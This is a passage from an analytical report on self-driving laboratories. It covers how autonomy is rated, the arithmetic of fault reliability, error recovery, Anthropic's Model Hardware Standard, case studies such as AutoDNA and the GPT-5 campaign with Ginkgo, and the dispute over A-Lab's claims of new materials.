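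Companies have their own reasons to promote autonomy. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude AI models, wants AI agents to help run autonomous experiments around the clock. Goel, in *Anthropic's new AI tool can conduct scientific experiments*, reports that an Anthropic manager described this as a move from digital analysis and hypotheses to laboratory experiments, and that the company wants new applications to raise its revenue. In its announcement, Anthropic discusses operating equipment and adjusting experiments, but does not propose that machines choose the goals. Ginkgo Bioworks, which also has an interest in promoting autonomy, likewise leaves the research direction to people.

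| Who | No hands in the laboratory | No human choice of experiment | No human choice of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Partly, as agents adjust steps and settings | No |
| Kitano, semi-autonomous stage | Largely | Yes | No |
| Kitano, explorer | Largely | Yes | Yes, apart from the owner's influence |
| Zhang and colleagues, long-term aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

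Kitano sets a stricter standard for autonomy than most of the scales do. He calls Adam and Eve highly automated but not autonomous, because people designed the problem and the process in detail. Yet he doubts that a completely autonomous laboratory is possible, since its owner's intentions will always influence how it runs.

### Why rare faults matter

Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercial robots could already automate 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols. This is encouraging for single protocols, but if a study needs five, each with an 87 per cent chance of being suitable, the chance that robots could do all five is about 50 per cent.

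Robots that can do every step also have to do it reliably. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and faults occur independently, the chance that a run of *n* operations finishes without a fault is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If each operation succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a run of 1,000 operations has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a fault. Raising the success rate to 99.99 per cent increases that chance to 90 per cent. A campaign can be much longer than 1,000 operations. The mobile robotic chemist ran 688 experiments, and if each took ten operations, the whole campaign would finish without a fault about once in a thousand attempts at the lower success rate and about half the time at the higher.

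Sceptics can fairly say that rare faults, more than clever software, will decide how long anyone can leave a laboratory alone. Supporters can reply that a fault doesn't have to end the run if the laboratory recovers from it. If the machine recovers from a share *r* of its faults, the chance of finishing without human help becomes

$$P = \left[1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)\right]^{n}$$

If each operation succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the laboratory recovers from nine in ten faults on its own, a run of 1,000 operations finishes unaided about 90 per cent of the time. Making every pipette and gripper ten times more reliable would have the same effect, but automated recovery may well be cheaper.

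The formula counts a recovery only if the machine detects and corrects the fault. It also assumes that faults are independent, but a bent gripper may drop one plate after another. For the same average fault rate, such clustering produces more runs with no faults but also some runs that lose most of their samples. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) therefore says that a reliable laboratory should detect failures promptly, stop them from corrupting later steps, and recover predictably where possible.

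### Automating the upkeep

Many of the tasks that keep people in automated laboratories never appear in a published protocol. Ochiai and colleagues call these tasks "care". People translate an experiment into instructions for the machines, book equipment, prepare reagents, clean up and deal with errors. For example, if a machine can't dispense 200 microlitres at once, someone has to notice and split the transfer into two of 100.

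The group's answer is self-maintainability, a system's ability to keep itself working despite wear, the consumption of materials and unexpected disturbances. The comparison is with a living cell, which takes in what it needs and discharges its waste. Four programs would share the work:

- The requirement manager asks the user for missing details, such as a deadline or the priority of a sample.
- The labware manager uses cameras and other sensors to track what is in the room, and estimates the position of objects that are out of view.
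- The device manager turns planned actions into commands for each robot or instrument.
- The central manager, probably a large AI model, plans the experiment and reserves what it needs.

To add 2 millilitres of growth medium to every well of a plate, the user currently checks when the pipetting machine is free, books it, fills the tubes, positions them with the plate and writes a program to match the layout. In the proposed laboratory, the user types the request and the system carries out all of these steps. If a robot drops one of several plates, the system prompts the user to choose whether to cancel the experiment or continue with the others. It then either clears everything away or skips the steps for the lost plate. People can therefore still make some decisions in a laboratory where they do no manual work.

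The paper presents a design and contains no experimental results. Three of its authors, including Takahashi, are inventors on patents or patent applications for self-maintainability, and another works for the robot maker Yaskawa. The design also has to leave part of the laboratory open for supplies to come in, and the group recognises this opening as a source of disturbances. A robot may restock the shelves from the door, but a person has to bring supplies to the door until deliveries are automated too.

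### Running in the dark

A "dark" laboratory is meant to run for long periods with nobody present and to handle its own faults. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* treats it as a step beyond the ordinary self-driving laboratory, but judges that robust recovery is still immature.

Laboratory software used to depend heavily on people to recover from errors. *AlabOS* (2024) describes a system that responds to some errors by retrying or by asking a person to check. When an error ends a task, the system notifies the operators, who remove or replace the affected samples, reset the devices and restart the remaining work. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes software that goes further and restarts a failed campaign by itself, unless the fault would happen again, as with an impossible recipe or a programming error. If the same fault occurs twice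 in a row, the software stops and requires a person, whatever the cause. It recognises a repeat by comparing the type of error and the device or setting involved. It ignores the wording of the error message because the volumes and times in it differ each time.

The rule is sensible because many faults, such as a dropped connection, disappear after a restart. But it only works when the equipment reports a fault. A robot can put a rack of vials down a few millimetres out of place and report that it succeeded.

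*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to catch this kind of mistake. A camera on the robot's arm photographs a printed marker, and the software uses the image to calculate where the arm is relative to the workstation. The robot does its task and then photographs the result at points where errors are likely. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, checks, for example, whether the rack is properly in its holder. If it isn't, the model outputs the direction of the error and whether the robot can recover. The team trained the model on 540 images of racks, some placed correctly and others deliberately misplaced.

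LIRA located the arm about ten times faster than the group's earlier method, in which the robot touches a fixed cube. It was nearly as accurate, with an average position error of 1.02 millimetres using a large marker, compared with 0.92 millimetres using the cube. In one workflow, LIRA cut handling time by 34 per cent. Its inspections were correct 97.9 per cent of the time. In an endurance test, the robot repeated a five-minute routine 100 times over eight hours and completed all 600 pick-up and insertion movements.

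These are good results. In the best case, if a robot with 99.9 per cent success per operation caught 97.9 per cent of its faults and corrected every one it caught, a run of 1,000 operations would finish unaided about 98 per cent of the time. But the model learned from misplaced racks, so its accuracy may not carry over to cracked vials or cloudy solutions. Zhou and colleagues describe automatic retries and replanning as future work, so error correction is less developed than detection.

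The endurance test is also too short to establish the reliability that a dark laboratory needs. After 600 successes in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 runs of 1,000 operations would finish without a fault. To show 99.99 per cent success with the same confidence, the robot would need about 30,000 successes in a row. At the pace of the test, that would take nearly 17 days without a break, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage.

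### Common standards for instruments

An AI agent also has to operate the equipment, and most instruments don't communicate in the same way. A-Lab's software manages 28 devices of 16 types, and each type needed its own hand-coded adapter, according to *LAP* (2026), which proposes a common protocol between agents and instruments. Standards for connecting laboratory instruments, such as SiLA, already existed, but Anthropic designed its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) specifically for AI agents, as Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* explains.

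In August 2026, Anthropic opened the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers (*Previewing the Model Hardware Standard*). MHS gives every device a driver with the same simple commands, such as "read" for a temperature and "write" for a new setting. Users add facts that an AI agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The standard works with AI models from any company.

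For long or very fast tasks, the agent writes a program that runs without it. When Claude aligned a laser, it repeatedly made an adjustment and checked the beam through a camera. It then wrote a fixed script that did the whole alignment with one command. Such a script is ordinary automation, and a person can check it before it runs.

The early results come from Anthropic and its partners, so they need independent checks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of drug-testing experiment about three times faster than before, and told *Nature* that a set-up that normally takes months had taken hours, as Mint reports. At the quantum-computer company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help. This is impressive for one recovery. Over 100 independent recoveries, however, the chance that nobody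 would have to step in is

$$0.993^{100} \approx 0.50$$

A shared language doesn't give an agent practical knowledge of the material it handles. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. Anthropic says that the model's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. The chief executive of Tetsuwan Scientific, an automation company that has tried MHS, says in Mint's report that a robot needs to know how viscous a liquid is and how fast to draw it up. MHS also can't yet control equipment that has no programming interface.

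### Whether a machine should choose the goal

Better fault recovery would not show that a machine should decide what to study. *Towards a new paradigm* argues that a larger search space doesn't determine which questions are worth pursuing. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, quotes the scientist Cong, who would let AI carry out experiments but leave people to frame the objectives, interpret the results, set the constraints and govern the risks. He worries that an AI system that interprets everything will start to make things up.

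Kitano allows for more human control than his target for 2050 suggests. He expects most institutions to monitor their AI scientists, partly because large experiments are expensive, and to prefer questions that matter to their funders. He wants people to command and monitor the systems to prevent misuse. Those people would also own the resulting intellectual property and be responsible for the outcome, because they decided to run the system.

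His remaining disagreement with supporters of human authority is about exploration. If people choose every problem in advance, he argues, the machine is less likely to find anything unexpected, so some institutions should let it run freely in areas that look unimportant. This is a reasonable case for giving a machine some freedom, but the choice still depends on values, because someone has to decide whether a tenth of the laboratory's time should go to apparently unimportant questions or to a disease that patients have now.

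### Whether search is discovery

Most SDLs optimise variables that a person has already named, but a discovery may show that a different variable matters. Kitano answers this objection with Herbert Simon's view that science is problem-solving, and cites Shinya Yamanaka, who found a way to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. Yamanaka narrowed the candidate factors with a computer search and then reduced them to four by experiment, which is the kind of work an SDL might do well. But Yamanaka had chosen the problem, and that choice was a large part of the achievement.

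Shirakawa's film is a harder case for full autonomy. The intern's mistake became useful because Shirakawa saw that the result was interesting. A machine that measured only what its protocol required might have recorded a failed run. A laboratory with excellent fault recovery might have done worse by detecting the wrong concentration, discarding the sample and repeating the step correctly. An autonomous explorer would need to examine at least some of its errors before correcting them, and tell a new phenomenon from a faulty pump. Neither LIRA's check for misplaced racks nor the restart rule in *La Agente Óptima* does this.

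## How autonomous today's laboratories are

Most claims about autonomous laboratories describe what the machines did. To test them, it helps to check whether people set the goal and search space, wrote the protocol, loaded and repaired the equipment, analysed the data, or judged the result. In four recent systems, people set the goal and judged the result but did different parts of the work in between. AutoDNA makes and reads DNA, a joint campaign by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks made a protein, a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studied yeast, and PoLARIS makes light-emitting crystals.

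### Running the experiments

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes, copies and sequences DNA when users type requests in ordinary language. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its six agents, which are built on large language models. Four handle planning: one drafts the procedure, one searches the literature, one suggests improvements when results are poor, and one checks that the reagents are in stock. The other two write the control code and run it.

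To write that code, the software first reads each instrument's manual and reduces the instrument to a few simple operations. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, becomes "set temperature" and "start". The coding agent used these operations to write working code for a test that detects particular genetic sequences, but without them it produced only an outline that no machine could run. A check against the instrument descriptions revealed that the code lacked a step, an omission that would have sent empty wells through the heater and the detector. The finished test identified the same samples as positive as a manual test did.

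In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back. The user typed one request to write the data and another to read it. The run took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and the only human work during it was replenishing reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the version published in *Nature* in November 2026 performed 11,382 operations on more than 20 kinds of instrument and recovered the data without error. People still restocked the supplies and serviced the machines.

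Wu and colleagues' run of 9,365 steps without human help is impressive. If each step had a 99.9 per cent chance of success and the software could not recover from faults, a run this long would finish unaided only about once in 12,000 attempts. If this was the only attempt, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.97 per cent of steps either work or recover without help. Wu and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, and any earlier failures would lower the 99.97 per cent figure.

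Part of the run also repeated a known procedure. The agents had worked out how to synthesise DNA in an earlier campaign, and they retrieved the stored instructions for the writing step. Following them required good automation but little autonomy.

The agents had more freedom in that earlier campaign. The user asked them to maximise yield first and minimise time second. The agents compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant, and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The yield of each step, in which a strand gains one base, rose from 93 to 98 per cent. When the agents shortened the reaction, the yield fell to 97.8 per cent and they stopped.

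Such gains compound, because the share of complete strands is the yield per step raised to the number of steps:

$$0.93^{8} \approx 0.56, \qquad 0.977^{8} \approx 0.83$$

At a yield of 93 per cent per step, just over half of all eight-base strands would be complete. Wu and colleagues measured an average yield of 97.7 per cent per step for one such strand. At that yield, 83 per cent would be complete, which is comparable with what human experts had published.

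Nobody gave AutoDNA's agents a list of variables to try, so there is a good case for giving the system a software score of 3 on Tom and colleagues' matrix. But its stock check rules out any procedure whose reagents are missing, so whoever orders the reagents still limits what the agents can try.

PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, does one kind of synthesis very quickly. It makes nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals billionths of a metre thick, from lead-free ingredients. It tests each recipe in a droplet that flows through a miniature reactor. Instruments measure how brightly the product glows, and software adjusts the amounts, temperature and reaction time for the next droplet. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports a single campaign of 120 experiments, or one every six minutes.

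The researchers chose the ingredients and told PoLARIS to look for the brightest product. There were billions of possible recipes, so a campaign that tried only 120 depended heavily on choosing them well. Milad Abolhasani, who led the work and co-wrote the performance metrics with Volk, says his team and the PoLARIS software together worked out why the best recipe worked. The claim that the product is the best in its class also comes from the team.

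### Choosing what to test

Tobias and Wahab list a case from 2021 in which a company's control software remotely ran a government laboratory's robots and optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations. OpenAI and Ginkgo later connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston for a much larger task. GPT-5 had to find the cheapest way to make a green fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) instead of living cells.

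Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates with four copies each of 78 recipes. A validation program rejected designs that the laboratory could not run, and robots carried out the rest. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The six rounds used 480 plates. The paper gives a total of 29,527 different recipes, although its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. Further tests brought the project's total to about 36,000.

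The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's group at Stanford University had reported. Jewett calls the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. That article gives the campaign's length as two months, but this covers only the last three rounds.

People did a lot of work between rounds. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol so that GPT-5 could work on the biology instead of debugging robot instructions. They also prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents. After GPT-5 noted wide variation between copies of the same recipe in the first round, staff tested and reformulated several stock solutions by hand. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra reagents, and people bought the ones they could find on the market, so the search space depended on both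 GPT-5's proposals and people's decisions about what to stock.

After the third round, staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA template. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a preprint of the Stanford group's paper. Costs fell sharply in the next round. Because staff made all these changes at once, nobody can say how much of the drop was due to GPT-5's designs.

The paper's figures do allow a rough split of the final saving. The cost per gram is

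$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre of reaction}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}$$

The Stanford recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre. The new one cost about $1,283 and yielded 3.04 grams. The lower cost per litre alone would have cut the cost to about $535 per gram, and the higher yield alone to about $551.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90 per cent of the Stanford recipe's cost. The standard protocol fixed both amounts, at 25 per cent lysate (Stanford used 30) and 5 nanomolar DNA (Stanford used about 8.7). GPT-5 chose the other reagents, which accounted for roughly a sixth of the saving. It still deserves some credit for the rest, since its recipes had to produce more protein from less lysate and DNA.

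The $422 figure also depends on manual work. The team retested the best recipes in small, hand-filled tubes because reactions usually yield more there than in the robots' plates, probably thanks to a better oxygen supply. In the plates, the cheapest recipe yielded 0.29 grams a litre, only a little above the roughly 0.25 that the team estimated for Stanford's recipe. Another of GPT-5's recipes is arguably the better result for an automated laboratory, because it yielded 0.72 grams a litre in plates and cost only $8 a gram more in tubes.

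At Chalmers, the software started earlier in the research cycle, with the hypotheses. The researchers assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast. A program that learns logical rules found 735 patterns in them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*. Combining these patterns with measurements of the cells' chemistry produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress.

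One language-model agent then drafted experiments, another picked the most suitable, and a third translated it into robot instructions, according to *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026). Robots grew the yeast for about 20 hours, with ten separate cultures for each condition. The software also detected that a proposed experiment repeated part of an earlier one, so the laboratory didn't use materials on it again.

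Some of the software's predictions held up. For example, arginine strengthened the effect of caffeine, which slows yeast growth. Others failed, including the prediction that lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar. Lysine protected the cells instead. In tests with formic acid, a control substance sometimes worked as well as the amino acid, so the researchers did not count those results as confirmation.

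People narrowed the 16 amino acids to five for testing. They also made the stock solutions, carried some plates between unconnected machines, and checked the experimental plans for safety. In this respect the laboratory is less autonomous than Adam was in 2009, since Adam could run unattended for a few days. The newer system draws on far more knowledge and measures more of the cell's chemistry, but its extra instruments meant people had to move more plates by hand.

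| Task | AutoDNA | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Chalmers | PoLARIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | User | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Set the search space | Agents, within the reagents in stock | People, with additions that GPT-5 suggested | Software, then people chose five amino acids | People chose the ingredients |
| Wrote the protocol | Agents | Ginkgo's staff | Mostly agents; people checked safety | One kind of synthesis; software varied the settings |
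| Loaded and maintained | People restocked and serviced | People prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents | People made solutions and carried some plates | The announcement doesn't say |
| Analysed the data | Agents | GPT-5 | Software | Software |
| Judged the result | Researchers, with manual and published comparisons | Researchers, with hand-filled tubes | Researchers | Researchers |

AutoDNA is unusual in the third row. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that in most SDLs, people specify the objectives, the workflow, the instruments and the basic way of interpreting measurements before a campaign begins.

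### Why ratings conflict

Each scale uses a different rule to reduce the six rows of that table to one level. Published ratings of the same laboratory therefore differ even when everyone agrees on what happened there.

| System | Rating | Rule behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robotic chemist | Level 3, Beal and Rogers | The machine runs repeated cycles, and people interpret the findings |
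| Mobile robotic chemist | A4, in a 2025 chemistry review | Robots handle nearly all the physical work, including set-up |
| A-Lab | Level 4, Tobias and Wahab | People supply goals, and the machine revises its plans |
| A-Lab | Level 5, Le Houx | The system forms its own hypotheses |
| Condensate platform, 2025 | Level 4, its makers' own rating | Repeated cycles and automated handling can be enough, even if people set the search space |

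The mobile robotic chemist's two ratings measure its physical and intellectual abilities separately. On the A1 to A5 scale, it gets credit for its physical independence. Beal and Rogers require a Level 4 machine to design its own tests, which the robot's search algorithm couldn't do.

The disagreement about A-Lab is over what counts as a hypothesis. Le Houx's rating fits if a hypothesis is a recipe, which the system proposes, and Tobias and Wahab's fits if it is the choice of target compound, which people make. Outside researchers have questioned the quality of A-Lab's early findings, but this doesn't change its level on either scale.

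Recent reporting supports the lower rating. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the robots halt when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student gets an alert and can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. An AI agent proposes the next round of experiments, but people set the direction and decide what to test. Le Houx defines Level 5 as research with no person involved, so today's A-Lab doesn't meet his own definition.

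The condensate platform studies dense droplets that separate out of a solution. Its Level 4 rating looks odd on Beal and Rogers's scale, where Level 4 machines design their own tests. The rating would be normal under Tom and colleagues' matrix, where a score of 2 on each axis gives Level 4 even if people choose every variable. PoLARIS would also be Level 4 under the matrix, but probably Level 3 on Beal and Rogers's scale.

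The Chalmers laboratory's rating could differ by two levels depending on the framework. Tobias and Wahab might put it at Level 4, because its software revises hypotheses as results come in. Under King's framework it would probably be at Level 2, because people carried plates and approved plans. King's rating is more useful to a safety officer, since the approval is a real check on each plan. A biologist who wants to know whether the software can produce new ideas would learn more from Tobias and Wahab's rating.

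### Interventions and unattended running time

Researchers could avoid much of this argument by reporting two quantities that don't depend on a scale. One is the number of times people intervene in a campaign, counting everything from refilling a reagent to correcting a conclusion. The other is how long the system has run without intervention.

Volk and Abolhasani distinguish how long a system has been shown to run from how long its makers think it could run. They also separate unassisted running time from assisted time, when people keep the system going by, for example, supplying fresh reagents. A laboratory that ran for a month with a fresh bottle of reagent every two days has demonstrated a month of assisted running but perhaps only two days unassisted.

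The count and the running time can tell quite different stories. Suppose people visit a laboratory seven times during a 168-hour campaign. If the visits are evenly spaced, the laboratory never runs alone for more than

$$\frac{168}{7 + 1} = 21\ \text{hours}$$

A laboratory with seven interventions in a week may need one every day, or it may need all seven on the first day and run alone for the other six. Only the second case shows that the laboratory can be left unattended over a weekend.

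The recent systems rarely provide enough information to calculate either quantity:

| System | Longest run reported | Interventions | Demonstrated unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA, 2025 version | 162.9 hours | Only restocking, with no count | Not given |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Six months, in six rounds | The main text describes them but gives no count | Not given |
| Chalmers | Cultures of about 20 hours | Press accounts describe three kinds but give no count | Not given |
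| PoLARIS | 12 hours | No count in the announcement | 12 hours at most for that campaign |
| Oxidant agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* | Nearly 8.5 hours without a message | None during that stretch | Nearly 8.5 hours for decisions |
| Zhou and colleagues' robot | 8 hours | All 600 movements succeeded | 8 hours, repeating one routine |

The two clearest figures for how long a system ran without human intervention are both about eight hours, and they come from the less ambitious systems. AutoDNA may well have run much longer between refills. A log of when people opened the machine would show whether it did, and AutoDNA's software already tracks the instruments and reagent stock.

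What AutoDNA did demonstrate is 162.9 hours without a repair. After *T* hours with no repairs, and if repairs come at random, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the average time between them is longer than about

$$\frac{T}{3} = \frac{162.9}{3} \approx 54\ \text{hours}$$

A laboratory that needs a repair every 54 hours on average could still run for a week without one by chance. Several more such runs would make the claim much stronger.

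A raw count of interventions is also flawed, because it gives them all the same weight. In the GPT-5 campaign, people must have loaded reagents many times, while the change of DNA template counts only once, yet that change could easily have affected the result more than all the loading. A useful report would therefore count upkeep, repairs and scientific decisions separately. AutoDNA's storage run would have many upkeep interventions and apparently no repairs or scientific decisions. The GPT-5 campaign would have several scientific decisions between the third and fourth rounds alone.

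Laboratories can also improve these numbers without becoming more capable. A bigger reagent bottle reduces the number of refills, and a shorter campaign leaves less time for anything to break. Ignoring faults is a worse way to improve them, because a robot that never checks its racks will never alert staff to a problem. GPT-5's validation program passed two flawed plates among the 480. In one of them, a unit-conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, and nobody found out until after the run. The two plates produced nothing useful, even though they needed no intervention. Unattended time therefore means little without the share of experiments that gave valid data. Smith and colleagues do report this share for designs, with more than 99 per cent of the plates having no fundamental flaw.

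### How far ordinary laboratories lag behind

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of how many ordinary laboratories use software to choose their experiments. The closest estimate is Beal and Rogers's 2020 judgement that most laboratories still work at Level 0, which Ginkgo repeated in 2025. That judgement is an informed impression rather than a survey result, and Ginkgo has an interest in describing the market as untouched.

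Buying robots doesn't necessarily make a laboratory more autonomous. Ginkgo Bioworks says many automated systems are underused because they were designed to run one or two workflows at high speed and can't be adapted when the research changes. The company sells a more flexible alternative, but its complaint is consistent with what independent researchers describe.

Price is an obstacle too. Scientific American reports that a Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, cost $47 million. A much smaller set-up at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, which isolates microbes from the guts of cattle, cost $1 million, and one automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. Customers of Ginkgo's cloud laboratory would not have to buy a system, but at the time of the article it was getting only a handful of new inquiries a day. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's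 chief executive, compares his laboratory to Waymo's driverless cars as they were five years earlier.

Industry has far more automation than universities do, and has had it for longer. Fox and Martens trace its large-scale use in biomedicine to drug companies, which built robotic workcells to screen big collections of compounds. One successor, the company Recursion, can run up to 2.2 million cell-imaging experiments a week. That takes a great deal of automation, but the number of experiments doesn't show who chooses them.

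Even well-equipped laboratories struggle to turn a written plan into a finished experiment. Researchers at PNNL built AutoLabs, a group of language-model agents that convert a chemist's request into instructions for a commercial robot. They tested it on five experiments, from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates. The robot's software accepted the final version's instructions every time for the first four experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth. But the robot fully carried out only two of the five, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. A person also reviews each protocol before it runs.

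The largest gap may be in setting up a new kind of experiment. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited impact of early SDLs to their narrow scope, equipment that doesn't work together, and a dependence on rules of thumb that people supply. Counting interventions during a campaign leaves out the engineering done beforehand, which might take a year for a campaign that runs unattended for a week.

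In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this preparation as the main bottleneck. Existing SDLs can run only the procedures they were built for, and each new experiment takes extensive manual engineering. Given a scientific goal and the available equipment, the group's software designs the laboratory's layout, builds a digital twin, and develops the robots' skills and the workflow. The group has used it with several robots and set-ups, and has tested the whole process in one real experiment, a synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). A laboratory that could do this routinely would save people more work than one that could run for a few more nights without being refilled.

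## What a person in the loop adds

A log of interventions shows how often people stepped in, but not whether they improved the science. People might improve an SDL's results by steering its search or catching its wrong conclusions. They might also keep the laboratory safe by supervising it, but that is a different job with different evidence. The fullest record of what people can catch by checking an SDL's work comes from A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic powders.

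### What A-Lab claimed

In November 2023, A-Lab's builders announced that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (71 per cent). According to Chemistry World, it ran about 21 experiments a day for 17 days. The targets came from a database of crystal structures that computers had predicted to be stable.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. For each target, models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise, an algorithm searched for a better recipe, mainly by avoiding reactions that had led to the wrong compounds.

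Everything therefore depended on identifying the product correctly. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network compared each pattern with a list of candidate compounds and selected the ones most likely to be present. It ran 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. A second program then did a Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern the proposed mixture should give and adjusted details such as the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

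The targets had no measured patterns to compare with, so the network learned from patterns simulated from the predicted structures. Its confidence could also be misplaced, because all 100 versions can agree on the wrong answer if the list of candidates is missing a known compound that explains the peaks.

People loaded powders, cleaned sample holders, and analysed the pattern by hand when the automatic refinement fitted badly. They also reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, which A-Lab could not decide to do by itself. This produced two more of the targets, for a total of 43.

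### What outside chemists found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was a new material. A-Lab's builders had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
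|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already on record | 3 |

The most common problem is missing evidence of order. A crystal containing magnesium and nickel is ordered if the two metals occupy separate, regularly repeating positions, and disordered if they are scattered at random over the same positions. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. A predicted compound can therefore look new when it is just an ordered version of a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades.

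Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people made by regrinding, is a good example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily from one oxide to the other. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide. In A-Lab's sample it was 4.2031, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms was about

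$$\frac{4.214 - 4.2031}{4.214 - 4.1718} \approx 0.26$$

The recipe called for 0.25, so the sample had the right ingredients in the right proportions. But the predicted, ordered structure should have produced extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, and these were absent. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years as a catalyst. The other compound from the regrinding, an oxide of yttrium, indium and gallium, had already been reported.

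Five more of the 36 were lead antimony oxides with a little of another metal, in the same family as the pigment Naples yellow. In the version with tin, the predicted and known compounds have almost identical diffraction patterns because tin and antimony scatter X-rays nearly equally. Refining that pattern could not have shown that the predicted compound was there, whether a person or a machine did it, so the laboratory needed another kind of measurement.

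Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs. They say their own fits could be improved. These limitations weaken any single reinterpretation, but they do little to support the claim that the materials were new, because the burden of proof lay with the people who made that claim.

### The reply and the correction

According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn with further evidence that A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients, but conceded that a person can do a higher-quality refinement. The group also said that "novel" had meant missing from its databases. Dairaghi (2026) calls this a semantic retort in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*.

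Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They accept that readers could misinterpret the claim of novelty, and say they meant materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, and referees reviewed the results. In 36 cases, the platform's conclusion was correct. In the other four, diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. The corrected paper reports success for 36 of 57 compounds, or 63 per cent, and its title no longer contains the word "novel".

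The 36 in the correction and the 36 that Leeman and colleagues criticised are different sets. The set they criticised included the two compounds from the regrinding and left out the seven partial successes. The set in the correction excludes the regrinding results and can include partial successes.

The two groups also apply different tests. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as a success if it gives either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, and by that test the software was right in nine cases out of ten. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the evidence established a new material, which it did in none of the cases. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the corrected record as evidence that A-Lab can run a campaign and use diffraction to guide it. That seems fair, but the corrected record doesn't support the original headline about discovery.

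### The check that was missing

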